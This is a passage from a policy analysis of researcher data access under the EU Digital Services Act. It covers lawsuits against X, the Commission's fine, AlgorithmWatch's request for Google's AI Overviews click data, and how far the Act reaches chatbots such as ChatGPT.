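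Some of these gaps have a reasonable purpose. A follower threshold protects people with small accounts who never expected researchers to collect their posts, and a platform that has removed an illegal post has good reason not to keep distributing it. But the same rules also block access to much of what researchers need to study. When Mimizuka and colleagues did their interviews, Meta let researchers download posts only from Facebook pages with at least 15,000 followers and profiles with at least 25,000. Many of the accounts promoting nudification tools on X are so small that similar accounts on Facebook would be far below either limit.

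A Meta spokesperson told Wired that CrowdTangle had covered only a fraction of the company's public data and called the tools that replaced it "the most comprehensive research tools to date". TikTok said that its tools comply with the DSA and that researchers can retrieve up to 100,000 video and comment records a day, although one of Mimizuka and colleagues' interviewees said he had never come close to that number.

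### The Berlin lawsuits

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit that studies elections, has taken X to court twice. It first applied for data in April 2024 and answered two rounds of questions. In July, X said it was reviewing the application. DRI heard nothing more until November, when it asked whether X had rejected the application and X confirmed that it had. A few weeks later, an X employee asked DRI whether his government affairs team could support DRI's activities on the platform during the German election campaign.

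DRI applied again in January 2025, this time only for data on the federal election of 23 February, and went to court on 4 February with the help of the Society for Civil Rights, a group that brings strategic lawsuits. Two days later, the court ordered X to provide the data. X objected and, according to Brussels Signal's *Berlin NGOs sue Musk's X over German election data access*, alleged bias because one judge had been a trainee at the Society for Civil Rights. Berlin Regional Court II's *Ruling on Case No. 41 O 140/25 ev* records that, after a hearing in May, the court revoked the order and made the applicants pay the costs. It held that they had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent. X did not have to hand over any data, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*.

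The judges accepted that researchers could sue in Berlin and described Article 40(12) as giving them a right of their own, but they left open whether DRI met the conditions for access. Wired therefore overstates DRI's success when it writes that the court found X should have granted access.

DRI went to court faster when X refused it data on Hungary's election of 12 April 2026. A different judge at the same court dismissed the case, ruling that German courts had no jurisdiction. On 17 February the appeal court reversed this and ordered X to provide API access without quotas until 30 June. A court spokesperson told Reuters that the decision took immediate effect (*German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*, 2026). In *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026), Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, who work for DRI and the Society for Civil Rights,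 say the court rejected X's arguments that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI's activism disqualified it. It also held that refusing access can be a civil wrong, which lets researchers sue where they work instead of in Ireland.

This ruling is the strongest support so far for Marsh's idea of access as a right, but other German courts do not have to follow it. Lawsuits are also a poor way to deal with refusals routinely. DRI's Duncan Allen told Wired that the organisation has to ask itself each time whether suing is worth the time and energy. AlgorithmWatch would also have had difficulty getting an urgent order, because German courts usually expect applicants to act within one or two months, and it spent the months after X's refusal waiting for a reply to its complaint. It could still have brought an ordinary lawsuit, but that would have taken longer.

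### The Commission's decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, and attributed €40 million of this to X's failures on researcher access. The reasoning became public in January 2026, when the House Judiciary Committee released a partly redacted copy of the decision. The Commission published the 181-page decision in May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

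Marsh and Seiling describe how unprepared X was. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and did not grant any. It later mentioned only three employees working on them, all part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply, but expected applicants to answer its questions within two weeks.

The decision also settles, at least for now, several points that X had used to turn researchers away. X may not charge for access, and it may not reject people because they work outside the EU or have no institution. Its terms may not forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. X had cited data protection to justify rejecting researchers outside the EU, but it was selling equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

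The most important point for AlgorithmWatch is that the Commission rejected X's view of systemic risk research as too narrow. X had argued that such research must examine the structure and operation of its systems, which would exclude studies of how bad actors use the platform. The Commission did not rule on AlgorithmWatch's application, but a study of accounts that promote nudification tools is plainly research into how people use X.

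X appealed on 20 February 2026, calling the investigation "incomplete and superficial" and accusing the EU of violating its rights of defence. The case is pending, so a court could still overturn these interpretations.

Meanwhile, X had to propose remedies. It promised free access, faster screening and new terms on scraping, according to the European Commission's July announcement, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators had found the plan insufficient overall, largely because of the audit arrangements, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X did not promise to stop blocking scrapers by technical means, and that nobody has defined the "appropriate volumes of data" it must supply.

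The Commission has moved more slowly against Meta and TikTok. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, as Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports. On 30 November 2026 it made commitments from Meta legally binding, but the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* lists only measures on reporting illegal content and handling complaints. The findings on researcher access therefore appear to still be preliminary after more than a year.

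### Is enforcement too slow?

Marsh called the fine on X "a positive step but also a somewhat hesitant one", given how flagrant and long-running the violations were. The dates support him, since European Commission (2026) covers violations going back to August 2023. The Commission sent X its preliminary conclusions in July 2024, but X still gave AlgorithmWatch its standard refusal about a year later. X has until January 2027 to fix the violations, almost three and a half years after the duty began. In that time, the European Parliament and Germany both held elections, and DRI had to go to court for data on Hungary's election.

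The Commission had some good reasons to be careful. This was its first decision of this kind, the company was likely to appeal, and a court could annul the decision if the Commission skipped steps. The Commission drew on exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts and on X's internal documents, and its decision gives applicants arguments they can use against every other large platform.

But this explains the time it took to reach a decision better than the delay since. Rebuilding an application process may take six months, but deleting a ban on scraping from the terms of service should take less, and the Commission could have set an earlier deadline for that. The Berlin court issued its first order within two days, which shows how quickly an authority can act when an election is close. The order's later reversal also shows the risk of acting that fast.

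Samuel argues that the only way for researchers to find out whether X has changed is to send it more applications. AlgorithmWatch has an obvious application to send, because the Commission has now rejected the narrow reading of systemic risk that would have excluded its project.

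## The request for Google's data on AI Overviews

AI Overviews are Google's AI-generated summaries, which appear above the links in its search results. Google introduced them in Germany in 2025. People who find an answer in a summary may not open the websites that supplied it, and those sites then lose visits that bring in advertising money and subscribers. AlgorithmWatch fears that newspapers and expert organisations will no longer be able to afford the work that the summaries draw on. It considers this a systemic risk under Article 34, which covers harm to fundamental rights, including media pluralism.

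The group also doubts that the summaries are reliable. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes some informal tests from September 2025, when it searched for information about the German government. Several summaries stated that Olaf Scholz was still Chancellor, four months after Friedrich Merz replaced him. According to AlgorithmWatch, Google had said it would not show Overviews for news or politics. By late October, political searches produced them less often, but AlgorithmWatch could not tell why. It does not report how many searches it ran, so the tests show that errors occurred but not how common they were.

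*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) offers better figures. Its researchers found summaries on 13.7% of the queries they tried, and on a smaller share of political ones. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in the summaries. Unsupported claims can still be true, so this is not an error rate. Like the chatbot audits, the study cannot show how many people read only the summary.

### The complaint and Google's reply

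AlgorithmWatch had already joined a complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur that called AI Overviews a "traffic killer". Its press release gives September 2025 as the date, but its longer article, published in late October, dates it to "earlier this month". September is right, since *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews* (Brooker, 2025) reported the complaint on 19 September.

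Most of the other signatories have a financial interest. heise's *AI summaries* lists Corint Media, which manages copyrights for publishers, the German Journalists' Association and several newspaper associations. It also discloses that heise's publisher belongs to associations that joined. These signatories argue that Google uses the media's work to build a product that competes with it. They wanted the European Commission to open proceedings because only the Commission can enforce the rules on systemic risk against very large services. Italy's media regulator made a similar referral to the Commission in April 2026 after newspaper publishers complained, according to Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026).

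Google denies a direct link between AI Overviews and falling clicks, according to heise's *AI Overviews*. In *Generative AI, not ad tech, is the new antitrust battleground for Google*, published by the trade publication Digiday, a Google spokesperson said that the company sends "billions of clicks" to websites every day and that AI features lead people to ask more questions. Google called many claims about lost traffic "highly incomplete" and said that sites gain and lose visitors for other reasons, such as the season or routine changes to its algorithms. These other causes are real, but one can't tell from a total in the billions whether clicks are falling.

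The best evidence against Google came a year later, in a study by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen. It found that AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by about 40% and brought "no measurable improvements in perceived search quality". Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, presents this as the proof regulators had lacked. The finding makes Google's denial hard to believe. But an outside study can estimate the effect only for the people it observes, while Google's records could show how the effect varies between countries, topics and kinds of website.

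AlgorithmWatch's main complaint about accuracy and other risks is that nobody outside Google can check what the company did before the launch. Its press release says that Google claims to have assessed the risks but that the details are "mysterious". In the longer article, AlgorithmWatch is less sure that Google assessed them at all.

### What AlgorithmWatch asked, and an invented example

On 29 October 2025, the day vetted access began, AlgorithmWatch announced a request for Google's internal data. Marsh said the organisation would ask "how many people are still visiting websites after searches" and how many stay on Google and read the AI summaries. He said companies had repeatedly asked researchers to trust that they had good data on risks, and "now we may actually see that data ourselves".

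Publishers cannot settle the dispute with their own visitor counts. Suppose a local newspaper used to get 20,000 visits a month from Google and now gets 12,000. Either of the two explanations below would account for that fall.

| | Before | If people search less | If people click less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that show the newspaper's link | 100,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that lead to a click | 20% | 20% | 12% |
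| Visits | 20,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

Websites may get fewer visits from Google because people search less, perhaps because an election is over, or because they click on fewer results when they do search. Overviews would not explain the first but are an obvious possible cause of the second. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs the number of searches and the share that led to a click.

Even these figures would not prove that Overviews were the cause. Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, which people would often have answered from the results page without one. A researcher would therefore want to compare similar searches with and without a summary, ideally using pre-launch tests in which Google chose at random who saw one. In its public description of the question, AlgorithmWatch asks only for the split between users who leave and users who stay. Google's records also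 cannot show who read a summary. They can show that one appeared and no click followed, but the same record would result if a person gave up in frustration.

Publishers now have some of this information. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that in mid-2026 the head of Reuters' digital business still complained that "there's not enough data" to decide whether to stay in Google's AI features. British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* says that in June the British competition regulator ordered Google to give publishers engagement data on their material in those features. On 1 December Google began showing site owners how many clicks they get from AI Overviews and how often people who see their links click on them, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews &amp; AI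 Mode*. A newspaper can use these figures to study its own traffic, but AlgorithmWatch would need them for thousands of sites, including small ones that have no reason to share them with a campaign group.

### What has happened to the request

AlgorithmWatch filed its request with the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, but Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán makes the decision because Google's EU establishment is in Ireland. The Bundesnetzagentur checks every part of an application and passes on any questions without settling them. Applicants can challenge only the final decision, according to the minutes of the Bundesnetzagentur's advisory council, *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 7. Sitzung des Beirates* (2026).

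No decision on AlgorithmWatch's request is public. Bundesnetzagentur's *Activity report 2025* (2026) counts eight applications in 2025 but does not name the applicants. Six applicants withdrew because they chose the easier route to public data, and one application went to Ireland on 29 December, after its author had withdrawn and revised it. By June 2026 the German regulator had forwarded three applications, of which two were open and one had failed (Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026)). AlgorithmWatch wants internal data, so it would have had little reason to switch to the route for public data. Its request is probably one of the three, though it may be the one that failed.

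The six withdrawals may not be good news. The public route is supposed to be quicker, but it again leaves the companies to decide which researchers get access. In January 2026 the regulator said it had not heard whether those who withdrew had found that route sufficient.

Across the EU, regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) gives no number of approvals and says the roundtable was meant to help launch the first requests to companies. In *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Irish law firm Matheson still expected the Irish regulator to issue its first order for data. More than six months after it began, vetted access had probably not yet produced any data.

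### A rejection from the same week

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were among the first to learn why an application can fail. TikTok had already refused Iamnitchi public data on Romania's election. On 28 October 2025, she, Goanta and a colleague applied through the Dutch regulator for TikTok data on how influencer marketing and live streams had made money from political content in that election. They wanted public posts that TikTok's API did not supply reliably, as well as internal material such as users' reports and the guidelines moderators follow.

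The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi write in *If at first you don’t succeed* that they failed five of seven criteria. They had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers, were independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure. They had also not justified the data and time periods they asked for, or explained how they would publish results without exposing personal data. They worked full time at two Dutch universities, but their proof was not in an official language of Ireland.

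This looks pedantic, and a regulator that wanted the system to work could have asked for a translation. But Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had written the application like an academic grant proposal, when it was a legal filing that a company could challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their institution's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also regret applying before the regulators had published much guidance.

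AlgorithmWatch applied just as early and probably has fewer such specialists. Its question is simpler, because it can be answered with totals and doesn't require anyone's posts. But AlgorithmWatch could find two of the criteria harder to meet than a university would. The EU's definition of a research organisation requires research or research-based teaching to be the body's primary goal, and AlgorithmWatch also campaigns. It had also just signed a complaint against Google alongside publishers who want compensation. Joining a complaint does not make a non-profit dependent on commercial interests, but Google would have an incentive to raise the point, and AlgorithmWatch would need to show that its funding and results are independent.

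### How "systemic risk" limits a request

The meaning of systemic risk determines what researchers can ask for, although none of the five failures concerned it. AlgorithmWatch can ask about clicks because it connects lost visits to media pluralism. It would struggle to justify a request about recipe sites, whose owners may be losing just as much money, or about Google's profits from its AI summaries.

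The regulator in the company's country decides whether the connection is good enough. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, warns that access therefore depends on that regulator's priorities. He hopes the board of national regulators will develop common criteria. There is little practice to build on yet. The Commission imposed its first fine over systemic risks only in 2026, €200 million against the online marketplace Temu, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 8. Sitzung des Beirates* (2026).

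AlgorithmWatch warns that a very broad definition could lead to unclear enforcement decisions, because almost any harm would count and companies could not tell what the law required, and that a very narrow one would keep researchers from investigating problems that nobody has studied yet. It proposes a "Dual Track" approach, which aims to combine broad research with clearly defined enforcement decisions.

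For AI Overviews, this would presumably mean that researchers could get data by showing a plausible link between lost clicks and media pluralism, while the Commission would have to meet a stricter test before it fined Google. That is sensible, since researchers cannot prove a risk before they have the data. The wording of Article 40 supports the looser test for researchers, because it covers research that contributes to detecting and understanding systemic risks, which need not already be established. But the rules on research and the rules on enforcement both rely on Article 34. A company could argue that a term in one law should have one meaning, and that a regulator who accepts a risk as a subject for research has partly conceded that it exists.

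### Privacy and trade secrets

Google now gives site owners figures on clicks from Overviews, so it could hardly object that it has none. An objection about confidentiality would be stronger. People's searches reveal illnesses, debts and sexual interests, often more frankly than their public posts. Even without a name, a series of searches from one person can be enough to identify them.

AlgorithmWatch does not need individual searches, though. Monthly totals for each country and type of website would answer its question, and Google could leave out groups so small that they might expose someone. For research that needs individual records, the regulator can require a secure system. The final delegated act did weaken one safeguard. Van de Kerkhof notes that the draft required regulators to consult a data protection authority, while the adopted text only allows them to. The Bundesnetzagentur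 says it consults the German data protection authorities closely anyway.

Applicants still lack EU-wide guidance on how data protection law applies to their requests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the board of European data protection authorities adopted on 17 September 2026, have no section on researcher access. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 6. Sitzung des Beirates* (2025), a German data protection official explained in October 2025 that the authorities were reserving the subject for a later publication. Without such guidance, regulators must decide for themselves whether an applicant's security plan is adequate, which was one of the points on which Goanta and Iamnitchi failed.

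Trade secrets are harder to protect by aggregating the data, because Google's totals may themselves be secret. Rivals, advertisers and publishers who are suing Google would value knowing how often a summary replaces a click. Vetted researchers must also publish their results, so a secure system would protect the raw data but not the main finding. The regulator could allow AlgorithmWatch to publish percentages or ranges instead of exact counts, or require it to delay publication. It should not accept secrecy as a reason to withhold the answer altogether, since any finding that Overviews harm the media would be commercially unwelcome to Google.

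A decision under the Digital Markets Act, which deals with competition, weakens Google's position. The Act obliges Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, and the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains how the Commission specified this in July 2026. Rivals that offer AI chatbots with search can also qualify. Crofts (2026), in *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’*, reports that Google had attacked the draft for "dangerously ineffective privacy protections". The plan covered data on queries, rankings and clicks, which are far more detailed than anything AlgorithmWatch seems to want. If competitors may have such data under safeguards, it is hard to see why a vetted researcher could not have totals.

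Google would have further ways to resist an order. Van de Kerkhof points out that researchers and regulators have little ability to check a company's objections. The company can also appeal under Irish broadcasting law, according to a copy of the Matheson article on Mondaq.

### Which AI services Article 40 covers

AI Overviews fall under Article 40 because they are part of Google Search, which the Commission has designated as a very large online search engine. The same applies to AI features in other designated services, such as Grok on X. In January 2026 the Commission opened a case over X's assessment of the systemic risks of introducing Grok, so it treats built-in AI as part of the service the company is responsible for.

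Stand-alone chatbots are covered only if the Commission designates them. In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT received this label because it can now search the web and the law has no category for large AI services, according to Bruns (2026), who reports a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

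The extra duties apply four months after designation, so ChatGPT's begin in December 2026. Researchers can then apply for OpenAI's records of what people ask about an election. Microsoft supplied this kind of data for Copilot without a formal order. The regulator has 80 working days to decide, so researchers are unlikely to receive any data before spring 2027. OpenAI may dispute how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, since many conversations involve no web search.

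The only other designated search engines in September 2026 were Google and Bing. Anthropic's Claude, Google's separate Gemini app and Microsoft's stand-alone Copilot therefore remained outside Article 40, even if people often asked them about politics or health. Models that businesses build into their own products were also outside it, unless the product was itself a designated service. In June the Bundesnetzagentur's advisory council decided to examine how far the DSA applies to stand-alone chatbots. The council also plans to contribute to a review of the whole law, due by 2027, which could give AI services their own category.
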